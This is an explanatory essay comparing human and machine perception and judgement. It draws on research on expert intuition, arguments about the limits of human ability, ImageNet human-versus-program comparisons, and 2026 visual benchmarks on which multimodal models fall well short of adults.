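# Can machines match human perception and judgement? What the measured strengths and limits of people imply

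## What it means for a machine to match human perception and judgement

To compare human and machine perception or judgement, researchers give people and a computer system the same task and score both against the same answers. By the 1950s, psychologists were comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Computer scientists have since run such comparisons on photographs, faces, medical scans, board games and world events. The results bear on the old question of how far artificial intelligence (AI) has to go before it sees and judges as well as people do. Psychologists have found that people's own scores on these tasks range from superb to hardly better than guessing. Machines may therefore have less far to go than many people assume, given how instant human recognition feels and how much expert intuition can look like magic.

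### The basic terms

Perception means using sensory input to tell what is present, such as which object is in view, whose face it is or how many cups are on a table. Judgement means reaching a verdict or an estimate from incomplete evidence when no rule settles the answer, as when a landlady decides after a short chat whether a lodger will pay the rent. Pattern recognition means classifying a new case by its similarity to cases learned before, usually without conscious steps, as when someone hears on the phone that a friend is tired. Much perception and a good deal of expert judgement work this way.

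Bias is error in the same direction across cases, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy every morning. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of identical cases, either between judges or by one judge over time. For example, a teacher might give an essay a B on Monday and, having forgotten it, a C on Friday. The ceiling is the best score anyone can reach given the available information or the answer key. If the answer key for a fifty-question quiz has two wrong answers, a contestant who answers every question correctly scores 48.

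Averaging people's independent judgements reduces noise but not bias, which matters whenever a group of people sets the standard. Suppose people guess a stranger's age, and their guesses are *b* years too low on average, with a standard deviation of *s* years. The mean squared error of one guess is *b*² + *s*², and that of the average of *n* independent guesses is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. With a bias of 3 years and a standard deviation of 8, one person is typically off by about 8.5 years and the average of sixteen people by about 3.6, and adding more people can't bring the typical error below 3.

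A specialist model is a system trained for one task, such as reading mammograms. A multimodal model is a general-purpose AI model that takes images as well as text. Both run inside a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information it retains and which tools it can use during a test.

### Who counts as the human

The claim that a machine matches humans has no meaning until it specifies which humans. They may be average adults, trained experts, the best individuals, or a group whose answers are pooled. The remaining gap is the difference in performance between those humans and the machine on the same task under stated conditions.

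In an invented test, twenty mushroom experts, a few hundred ordinary adults and a machine each look at 200 photographs of wild mushrooms, half of them poisonous, and have ten seconds to call each one edible or poisonous. The answer key is wrong for six photographs, so someone who judged every mushroom correctly would score 97%. The machine scores 86%.

| Human reference (invented scores) | Human score | Machine's position at 86% |
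|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 61% | 25 points ahead |
| Trained experts, on average | 84% | 2 points ahead |
| Best single expert | 93% | 7 points behind |
| Majority vote of the twenty experts | 95% | 9 points behind |

The machine's 86% is above the average expert's 84% but below the best expert's 93%, so a press release could truthfully say that it beats experts and a critic could truthfully say that it falls well short of them. Both should be more careful with the numbers. A score of 86% on 200 photographs has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the machine's lead over the average expert may be luck. The best expert's score probably overstates that expert's skill. If all twenty experts were equally skilled and each expected to score 84%, the luckiest would still score about 89% on one test and would probably do worse on the next.

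The test conditions also affect whether a machine appears to match people. An expert identifying a mushroom in a wood would smell it, cut it and look under the cap. A test on photographs removes those cues and so lowers the human reference, perhaps by a lot. If the machine's harness lets it consult a field guide while the experts work from memory, the comparison partly measures the benefit of having the guide.

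### The argument from human limits

Some people reason from the measured limits of human ability to the prospects for machines. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The target for a machine is the ability people show under measurement, whatever their reputation.
2. Measured ability has bounds, and on some tasks the bounds are low.
3. The causes of those bounds, such as lapses of attention, small working memory, noise and limited experience, need not bind a machine.
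4. So it is feasible to build machines that match people.

The conclusion is only that machines can match people. It does not establish when they will or at what cost, or whether one system could match people at everything or each task would need its own specialist model. The fourth line also does not strictly follow from the third, because a machine without human weaknesses may still lack human strengths, and it may have limits of its own that no study of people would reveal.

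The first premise is the least controversial, but it needs support, because reputed and measured ability would be the same if reputations were accurate. The best account of when reputations are accurate comes from a collaboration between two psychologists who had expected to disagree.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts, such as firefighting commanders, whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they agreed on most points. Both accept a definition by the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, which supplies the answer.

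If that is what intuition is, it should be trusted only when two conditions hold. The environment must have sufficient validity, meaning that the available cues are reliably linked to the outcome being judged. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, and so does an infant about to fall seriously ill. Public information that predicts the price of a single stock probably does not exist, since the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust the intuitions of experienced fire commanders and nurses more than those of traders. An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves the odds, even though a player can still lose any one hand.

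Feedback can be misleading as well as absent. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which helped make his predictions come true and would have made his record look excellent.

Professions divide roughly as the two conditions predict. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein draw on, the psychologist James Shanteau found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it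 is the rule. "Expert level" is therefore a poor description of a person, and is better applied to performance on a particular task.

An expert's confidence can't replace missing measurements either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and each time he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, but Kahneman continued to feel the same insight even after learning this.

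All this supports the first half of the argument from human limits, because people can gain a reputation for good judgement with little ability when their environment is unpredictable or feedback is poor. But low human scores in an unpredictable environment may reflect a limit on how well anyone can predict it, including machines. A machine that matches professional stock-pickers may therefore have shown very little skill. Where cues are good and feedback is quick, people tend to find the cues, so a machine must perform well to match them.

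Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to do much better than people in two quite different settings. The first is low-validity environments, where a formula can pick up weak cues and, above all, apply them consistently. The second is highly predictable environments, where people already perform almost perfectly but make mistakes when their attention lapses; their example is the automatic train at an airport. They warn against treating people's losses to algorithms as proof of ineptitude. They also set conditions for using algorithms: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and circumstances unlikely to change. They were writing in 2009, largely about simple statistical formulas. A system that learns its own cues from raw images has less need for a list of variables, but it still needs the measurable outcome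 and the similar cases.

### Limits that need not bind a machine

The fullest treatment of the third premise, that the causes of human limits need not apply to machines, is *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) by Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute. Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals, and divides it into pattern recognition and mental simulation.

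A story from Klein's fieldwork illustrates recognition and simulation. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter than such a fire should make it and oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was centred in a basement he did not know existed. His unease was a case of recognition, because the scene did not fit the pattern of a kitchen fire. With more time, he might have gone on to simulation, working out in his head what kind of fire would be hot, quiet and barely affected by water.

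Sotala grants that prediction has limits. Small measurement errors grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, which is why weather forecasts become less accurate, and many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to extend further into the future. In the 2016 preprint of the article, Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who draws the strong conclusion that more computing power does not help beyond some horizon, and that there is therefore probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be.

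Sotala argues that a limit can exist even if people are far from reaching it. In one large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other entrants were about events 100 days away, so most people, at least, fell well short of what the information allowed. Klein's research suggests that people's mental simulations rarely go beyond about three causal factors and six steps, probably because of limited working memory. The width of the birth canal, the energy a brain consumes, the speed of nerve signals and the share of brain volume taken up by wiring are further constraints. Sotala reasons that it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped helping exactly where human biology reaches its limits. More ability does seem to keep helping up to the edge of the human range. In a long-running American study of exceptionally talented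 young people, 32% of those in the top quarter of the top 1% went on to earn doctorates, against 20% of those in the bottom quarter of that 1%.

Whether an environment meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition, validity, depends partly on who is looking for cues in it. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of which cues mattered, though the atmosphere itself had not changed. A system that can search more data might therefore find usable cues in a field where people find almost none.

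This evidence makes the third premise plausible, and quite strong for tasks that depend on memory or on weighing many factors at once. It does not show that any particular machine escapes the limits. Sotala points out that human working memory differs from a computer's memory, that adding chips would not automatically enlarge a computer's equivalent of it, and that the learning systems of the time used much more limited models than humans do. The pre-review draft claimed that the limits of prediction hardly amounted to a meaningful upper bound on AI, but the revised article concludes only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Nearly all of the evidence concerns prediction and expert decisions, and Sotala says little about plain seeing, where one of the two classic objections begins.

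### Moravec's paradox and Dreyfus's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Seeing and moving rest on hundreds of millions of years of selection and on large parts of the brain that work outside awareness, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and much less developed. People therefore find arithmetic harder than crossing a cluttered room because they are far less well equipped for it.

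This weakens the argument from human limits, because a human score shows what level a machine must reach but not how hard that level is to reach. Some tasks that people do badly, such as long division, were trivial to automate, while tasks that people do without noticing may require an enormous amount of processing. Averages over the tasks that psychologists find interesting could therefore mislead badly, since few researchers test adults on things every adult can do. Moravec expected machines to catch up once they had enough computing power, so his paradox is a reason to doubt confident predictions about when and in what order machines will match people on different tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can't.

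The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected more radically, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986), that nobody could capture expert intuition in rules. On the brothers' account, beginners follow explicit rules, such as changing gear at a given speed, but experts no longer need them and simply see what the situation calls for. An engineer who interviews experts and writes down their rules will therefore collect the rules they used as beginners, and a program built on those rules will not get beyond a middling level of skill.

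Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers used structured interviews about particular incidents to identify a range of cues the nurses relied on. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a training programme around these cues. So even when experts cannot explain their skill, it may rest on cues that somebody else can identify, though a list of cues may well not capture the whole skill.

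Dreyfus was criticising programs made of hand-written rules. Most current systems learn from examples, so no one has to state the rules, and in that respect they resemble his expert more than his beginner. But in the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that there are countless ways to generalise from a set of examples, and that a learning system will do it the way people do only if it shares something of human bodies, needs and concerns. This argument can be tested, because if he was right, learning systems should do well on cases close to their training examples but make mistakes no person would make when the cases change.

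### What evidence would bear on the dispute

The strongest evidence for the argument from human limits would be a machine that matches a demanding human reference, such as the best individuals or a pooled group, on cases absent from its training data, with the same information and comparable time. The evidence would be stronger still if the machine kept its score when superficial features of the task changed. The third premise also implies, more narrowly, that machines should gain most where human errors come from lapses, forgetting or inconsistency. If a machine outperformed people without showing that pattern, the premise would not explain its success.

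Moravec's paradox would gain support if machines kept failing at things small children do without effort while outperforming experts at work that looks harder. If those failures shrank steadily as data and computing power grew, the paradox would apply only to earlier machines. Dreyfus's revised objection would be stronger if machines' high scores collapsed under changes a person barely notices, or if machines made confident errors that no person makes. Evidence that systems without bodies or needs generalise to unfamiliar cases as people do would weaken it.

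Many results should change no one's view very much. Beating bored, unpractised volunteers is weak evidence that a model can match trained people. If the test setup shrinks images until the detail is lost, a poor score reveals little about the model's ability. High scores on published questions may reflect memory of the answers. A single score also doesn't show what a system, or a person, could do under better conditions. When a specialist model reaches expert level on one task, it shows that a machine can do that task at that level, but a sceptic can accept this and still doubt that any one machine will ever have the breadth of an ordinary adult.

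## Recognising objects in photographs

Naming the object in a photograph tests little besides perception, and people are very good at it. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft claimed that a machine had overtaken people at this task on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The claim is one of the best known of its kind, but its human score came from one person. Later work with more people, better labels and new photographs gave a rather different result.

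### What people see at a glance and remember

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, for 20 milliseconds each, and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. In tasks of this kind people are right about 94% of the time, and their quickest responses come within 300 milliseconds, including the time it takes to move a finger. Electrical recordings from the scalp suggest that the brain distinguishes pictures with animals from pictures without them in about 150 milliseconds.

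Practice does not make this any faster. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) found that after people had trained on a set of photographs for three weeks, they sorted completely new scenes just as quickly as the familiar ones. The visual system apparently has a fixed number of stages that it can't skip, a biological limit that machines need not share. But people who handle new scenes as fast as familiar ones are also generalising very well, which Dreyfus doubted machines would do. People also often miss large changes in parts of a scene that they are not attending to.

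People also remember pictures far better than most would expect. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed people pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours. They then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. People picked the right picture 92% of the time when the other showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Guessing would have scored 50%. If people either remember a picture or guess, a score of 87% means they remembered about 74% of the pictures, or some 1,850 objects, well enough to notice a change of state or pose. Brady and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on what memory can hold.

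Similar pictures interfere with one another in memory, but only moderately. In a later experiment with 2,800 pictures, Konkle, Brady and colleagues found that people still scored 82% when they had studied sixteen examples of the same category (*Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, 2010). This ability seems to depend on meaning, because people store such detail only for pictures that connect with something they already know. A machine could easily match it, since a computer that kept the image files would score 100%. It matters for recognition because it gives people a very large stock of past cases to compare with a new one.

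### How one person became the human score

ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest that used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 100,000 for testing. Programs could name five categories for each test photograph, and the top-5 error is the proportion of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. Guessing five categories at random would give an error of 99.5%.

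Allowing five guesses makes sense when a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a laptop, a mouse and a mug. But it also lets a program be marked correct without telling similar categories apart. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that can recognise a turtle but not its kind can list all five, and one will be correct.

In 2014 the winning program, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest, wanted to know how people would compare, and *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) describes how hard this was to measure. He considered hiring online workers and then students, and eventually recruited expert labellers from his own laboratory. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100, but people still kept overlooking the right category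 and made errors on as many as 13 to 15% of the pictures. He therefore decided to label the pictures himself. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, with thirteen example pictures beside each category name.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the error rates of two people who labelled photographs. The first had an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs, and his result became the widely quoted figure for human error. The second practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from failing to notice the right category in the list.

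| Year | Who or what | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winning program | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, winning program | 16.4% |
| 2014 | Karpathy's colleagues, little training | up to 15% |
| 2014 | Second trained person, 258 photographs | 12.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, winning program | 6.7% |
| 2014 | Karpathy, 1,500 photographs | 5.1% |
| 2015 | Microsoft's program | 4.94% |
| 2015 | ResNet, winning program | 3.57% |
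| 2017 | SENet, winning program | 2.25% |

The winners' errors come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Between 2012 and 2015 the programs went from slightly worse than barely trained people to better than the most patient person tested. Microsoft published the first claim to have passed people in early 2015, but the margin was tiny. Its program's error of 4.94% amounts to 74 photographs in 1,500, and Karpathy missed 76. His score alone has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Later winners beat Karpathy's 5.1% error by a clear margin, so the remaining objection is to the human figure itself.

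Karpathy wrote in an update to his own post, "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise reduce the error, and he guessed that a group of dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. On 204 photographs that both Stanford labellers had judged, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. That figure understates human error, because the labellers had five guesses each, or ten between them.

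Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistake. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 28 of Karpathy's 76 errors involved fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 kinds of dog in the contest. In 18 he did not realise that the right category was on the list, and in 4 the thirteen examples of a category misled him about how much it varies, as when every example of a breed was black but the dog in the test photograph was brown. So about two-thirds of his errors came from not knowing the categories well enough, and very few from failing to see what was there. GoogLeNet missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem. Karpathy made no errors of this kind, since a person can infer a barely visible quill pen from the way someone is holding it. GoogLeNet also struggled with photographs that had colour filters and with drawings, toys and statues.

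This pattern only partly fits the argument from human limits. Limited experience of dog breeds was a human weakness, which GoogLeNet avoided by training on a million photographs. But despite that training, GoogLeNet could not use context in a way that Karpathy could without any practice.

### Five people, corrected labels and new photographs

The contest's official labels were a problem for both people and programs. To collect pictures for a category, the organisers searched the web for its name and asked people whether each picture showed something in that category. Nobody checked whether another of the 1,000 categories fit as well or better. Sometimes the official label is not what people would call the main object in the picture. Programs still predict such labels more often than they would by chance, so they have learned quirks of the collection that have little to do with seeing.

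In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tried to correct both the image labels and the human accuracy figure that machines are compared with. Three of them spent three months reviewing every label that 72 programs had proposed for some 40,000 photographs, marking each as right or wrong. They found that 18% of the ImageNet photographs they checked had more than one correct label. Their new measure counts a single guess as correct if it matches any valid label, which makes it stricter than top-5 accuracy but more lenient than requiring the guess to match one official label.

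Half of the photographs came from a new test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had built it by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and found that programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on the new pictures. Programs that had improved on the old pictures improved even more on the new ones, so years of competition on one test set, which might have produced programs that suited only that set, can't fully explain the drop.

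The five people tested were all co-authors of the study. They trained for about two months, with immediate feedback on difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and rays. They wrote a 400-page guide to the distinctions between categories and took advice from a woman who had judged dog shows for twenty years. Each of them then labelled 2,000 photographs, half old and half new, over four weeks. They could consult the guide and 100 sample pictures per category, and the typical person spent 36 hours labelling.

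| Accuracy under the corrected labels | ImageNet, all | New set, all | ImageNet, objects only | New set, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained people (lowest to highest) | 92–97% | 91–97% | 97–99% | 97–100% |
| Best program tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, a standard older program | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

On the original photographs, the best program did about as well as the five people, three of whom scored slightly higher than it and two slightly lower. On the new photographs, all five people beat it. Each person's score differed by no more than one point between the two sets, while the programs' scores fell by five to eight points, even for one trained on a billion Instagram images. People could be expected to be steadier, since they were recognising objects such as cups and nails, while the programs had been fitted to one collection of pictures.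 In 2020 this was decent evidence for Dreyfus's later argument that learning systems generalise differently from people.

People and programs tended to fail on different categories. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 programs got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. On new photographs from the 590 object categories, the best human score was nearly 11 points higher than the best program's. People handle cups all their lives, but few have had the practice and feedback in telling terriers apart that Kahneman and Klein say expertise requires. Some of the dog photographs may be impossible for anyone to identify correctly, since a photograph does not always show whether a dog is a pure breed or a mix.

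The comparison was fairer than earlier ones but not perfectly neutral. Three of the five people had helped to write the answer key, although they stayed away from the pictures for six months before the training. The other two, who had never seen the pictures before, still beat the best program on both sets. All five later reviewed the labels that the group had proposed, with programs' predictions mixed in to hide the source of each label. People also had no real time limit and spent up to 40 minutes on a single photograph. Patience alone does not explain their lead, because each of them also did better than the best program on photographs that they typically labelled within a minute.

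These results come from the programs of 2020, which are now long out of date. Benchmark scores had also become harder to interpret by then. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected careful new labels from people and found that recent gains were substantially smaller by those labels than by the original ones. The best programs also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did, so a higher score against the original labels may no longer mean better vision.

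### Distorted pictures and shared mistakes

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and 52 programs on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. Earlier programs had done badly on such pictures. The best of the newer ones, which had learned from far more images, matched or beat people on most of the sets. However, the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the study compared the programs with people who had no time to look again.

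Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different pictures. To measure how far their errors overlap, researchers compare *c*, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, with *e*, the share expected from their accuracies alone. The result, κ = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If two people are each right on 90% of pictures, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 89%, κ is about 0.39.

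The practical ceiling for a machine meant to err as people do is the level at which pairs of people make the same mistakes as each other. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that level for altered pictures. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that programs fell well short of it, though those trained on more data came closer. They also found that programs tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when trained in quite different ways.

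The test itself can also create shared mistakes. In the counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published in 2014, GoogLeNet missed 30 of the 76 photographs that Karpathy missed. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have missed about five of them. The resulting κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.3. Wrong labels and cluttered scenes lead to errors for both people and programs, so some of this agreement probably comes from the test and is weak evidence about how either of them sees.

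### Giving people and machines the same test

How long people see a picture strongly affects whether they can recognise what is in it. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), David Mayo and colleagues used viewing time to measure a picture's difficulty. They showed people pictures for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and recorded how long they needed to name the object. By this measure, ImageNet and the similar collection ObjectNet have too few hard pictures, and nearly 90% of programs' measured performance came from pictures that people find easy. Programs' accuracy fell steeply as pictures got harder, though it fell least for models that had learned from images together with text. A high average may therefore mostly reflect performance on easy pictures, so a researcher who wants to know whether a machine matches people needs to report results on hard pictures separately.

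Hurried people also make some mistakes that look typical of machines. An adversarial image is one altered, often very slightly, to make a program misname it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues built adversarial images that, according to Shankar and colleagues, fool both programs and people who are short of time. People in the experiment saw each image for less than a tenth of a second before choosing between two categories, and the alterations made them more likely to choose the wrong one. This weakens the claim that only machines make such errors. It does not show that people are as easy to fool as programs, because the effect depended on rushing them, while programs can fail on such images without any time limit.

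A well-known difference between people and machines turned out to depend on how researchers had chosen the pictures. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly trimmed photographs or lowered their resolution, keeping any smaller piece that people could still recognise, until one more small reduction made most people fail. They called this sudden drop the recognition gap. Computer programs given the same pieces showed a much smaller drop, which suggested that people relied on certain crucial features in a way that the programs did not.

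But the search had selected pieces of images that people could only just recognise, and there was no reason for the programs' limit to be in the same place. A program with a different limit would recognise both a piece and its slightly reduced version, or neither, so it would show no sudden drop. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a neural network instead of people. When they slightly reduced the pieces that the network could only just recognise, its performance dropped about as sharply as people's had. People and the network may still rely on different features, but the gap between the human and program drops is no longer evidence that they do.

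### Ambiguous pictures and human-like vision in 2026

When a picture has no correct answer, accuracy can't separate people from machines, but researchers can still compare where each switches from one label to another. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) started from the old drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures from blends of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit", ranging from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. Eight programs trained on ImageNet judged the same pictures.

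For each observer, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, P(rabbit) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))), where α is the proportion of rabbit in the blend. The tipping point α₀ is the blend at which the observer answers "rabbit" half the time, and β measures how abruptly the answers switch. The human tipping point was between 47% and 49% rabbit, depending on how strictly the generator followed the blended description. The programs switched to "rabbit" at lower proportions, with tipping points between 36% and 46%, and most switched more abruptly than people did. A second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, gave similar but smaller differences in tipping point.

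The scale used to define the even blend comes from another AI model's way of representing words and pictures, so the blend is not a neutral standard. ImageNet also defines ducks narrowly, with one category for drakes and another for red-breasted mergansers, compared with three for rabbits and hares. The programs may therefore lean towards rabbits partly because of what their categories cover. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the programs' training or the generated pictures. They tested only older specialist models and name multimodal models as a next step.

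The way a program learns can also affect how closely its vision resembles a person's. Most of the programs in this history learned only to assign the right label. Others learn what images tend to look like, which is also how image generators work. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same design and the same data for each task, varying only the balance between these two aims. They compared the networks with people on six tests. One used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People classify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while many programs classify them by texture. Other tests concerned how glossy a surface looks, how uncertain people are about a picture, and which parts of it they use to recognise the object.

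On all six tests, the most human-like network was one that pursued both aims. The networks shared the same design and data, so the balance of aims is a more convincing explanation than it would be in a comparison of unrelated programs. Chang Ortega and colleagues mention one such comparison. Image generators had seemed to share people's preference for shape, but other researchers partly reproduced the effect by blurring the pictures they gave to an ordinary program. The new networks were small research models, so it is uncertain whether the same balance would make the largest current systems more human-like or more accurate.

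## Counting, tracing lines and other visual tasks people find easy

A person can name the main object in a photograph after one glance, but needs several to count the sheep in a field or follow one cable through a tangle. People can tell at a glance how many things they see only up to about four. Beyond that, they have to move their attention from item to item and remember which ones they have counted. This is slow, but almost any adult can do it. In 2026 several research groups gave multimodal models tasks of this kind, and some found far larger gaps between people and models than the careful ImageNet comparison of 2020 had.

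### Puzzles from children's textbooks

BabyVision, which appeared in January 2026, has 388 questions that involve spotting small differences, following lines and paths, picturing solid shapes and completing patterns. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026, *Baby Vision*) drew up a list of 22 types of task from textbooks for children under twelve and tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones and wrote a question for each. Two experts checked every answer.

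Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%.

| BabyVision task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Following a line through crossings | 100% | 83.3% |
| Choosing the correct view of a solid object | 93.8% | 66.7% |
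| Counting identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Counting the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% |
| Finding the same figure | 80.0% | 14.7% |

Each task has only about eighteen pictures on average, so small differences between rows mean little, but most of the gaps between the columns are not small. Even on tasks the adults found fairly hard, such as finding the same figure, the model did far worse.

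Chen and colleagues also compared the models with children, but with much less evidence. Eighty pupils from one school, twenty each aged three, six, ten and twelve, had a 45-minute class period to answer 20 of the questions. Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds and was the only model consistently above the three-year-olds. That 20-point gap is four questions, and the margin of error for a model that gets about half the questions right is roughly 22 points either way. The claim that the best model fell between a three-year-old and a six-year-old is therefore uncertain, while the gap with adults is well established.

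*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) reports better data on children, from 1,547 five- to twelve-year-olds in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It used tests that psychologists had already checked for reliability. The six multiple-choice tasks were vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, stories about what other people believe, picture grids with a missing piece, and mental rotation. In mental rotation, the child sees a shape and decides which of two others is the same shape rotated, the other being its mirror image.

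No child saw every question. To compare children who had answered different ones, the researchers estimated each child's ability θ and each question's difficulty δ together. In the simplest version of their method, the chance of a correct answer is e^(θ−δ)/(1 + e^(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty.

The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. On mental rotation, all of them, including GPT 5.3 and two Gemini models, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even these three did not do very well on the picture grids. This is close to the pattern Moravec described. The models also differed from the children in what they found hard. Children did relatively better on addition and models on fractions, and children found flat shapes easier to rotate while models found solid ones easier. But the researchers shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, and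 stronger models have since appeared.

Chen and colleagues think that models fail on such puzzles because they turn the picture into words and then reason about the words. To choose the piece that fits a gap, a person would compare the outlines. Gemini instead described the candidates in its written reasoning as having a "shoulder" or a "neck", and it chose the wrong one.

Models might do better if they could answer by drawing instead of in words. To test this, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles so that image generators could trace the route or circle the difference. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved a single maze. The comparison is weak because these were different systems from the models in the main test, but the result gives little reason to think that models can work out the answers but fail to put them into words.

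### Pictures that no short description captures

Some pictures contain too much detail for any short description. Twenty dots scattered over a page, for example, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test built from such pictures so that anyone trying to answer would have to keep looking back at them.

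For each picture, a program drew a random diagram with a known correct answer. An image generator then redrew the diagram as a realistic scene, turning tangled curves into ropes on driftwood, for example. There are 17 tasks with five pictures each. In some, the observer counts scattered things, such as separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph. In others, the observer follows a rope and lists the labelled points along it, or compares shapes in different parts of the picture. An answer counts only if it is exactly right.

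Three people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, taking about 34 seconds per picture. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 9 of the 85, or 10.6%, and none on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people is a tiny group, but even the lowest scorer beat GPT-5.5 by more than 83 points. The human scores also help to validate the answer key, because people could not have matched it so closely if the image generator had often merged two fields or added a loop of rope.

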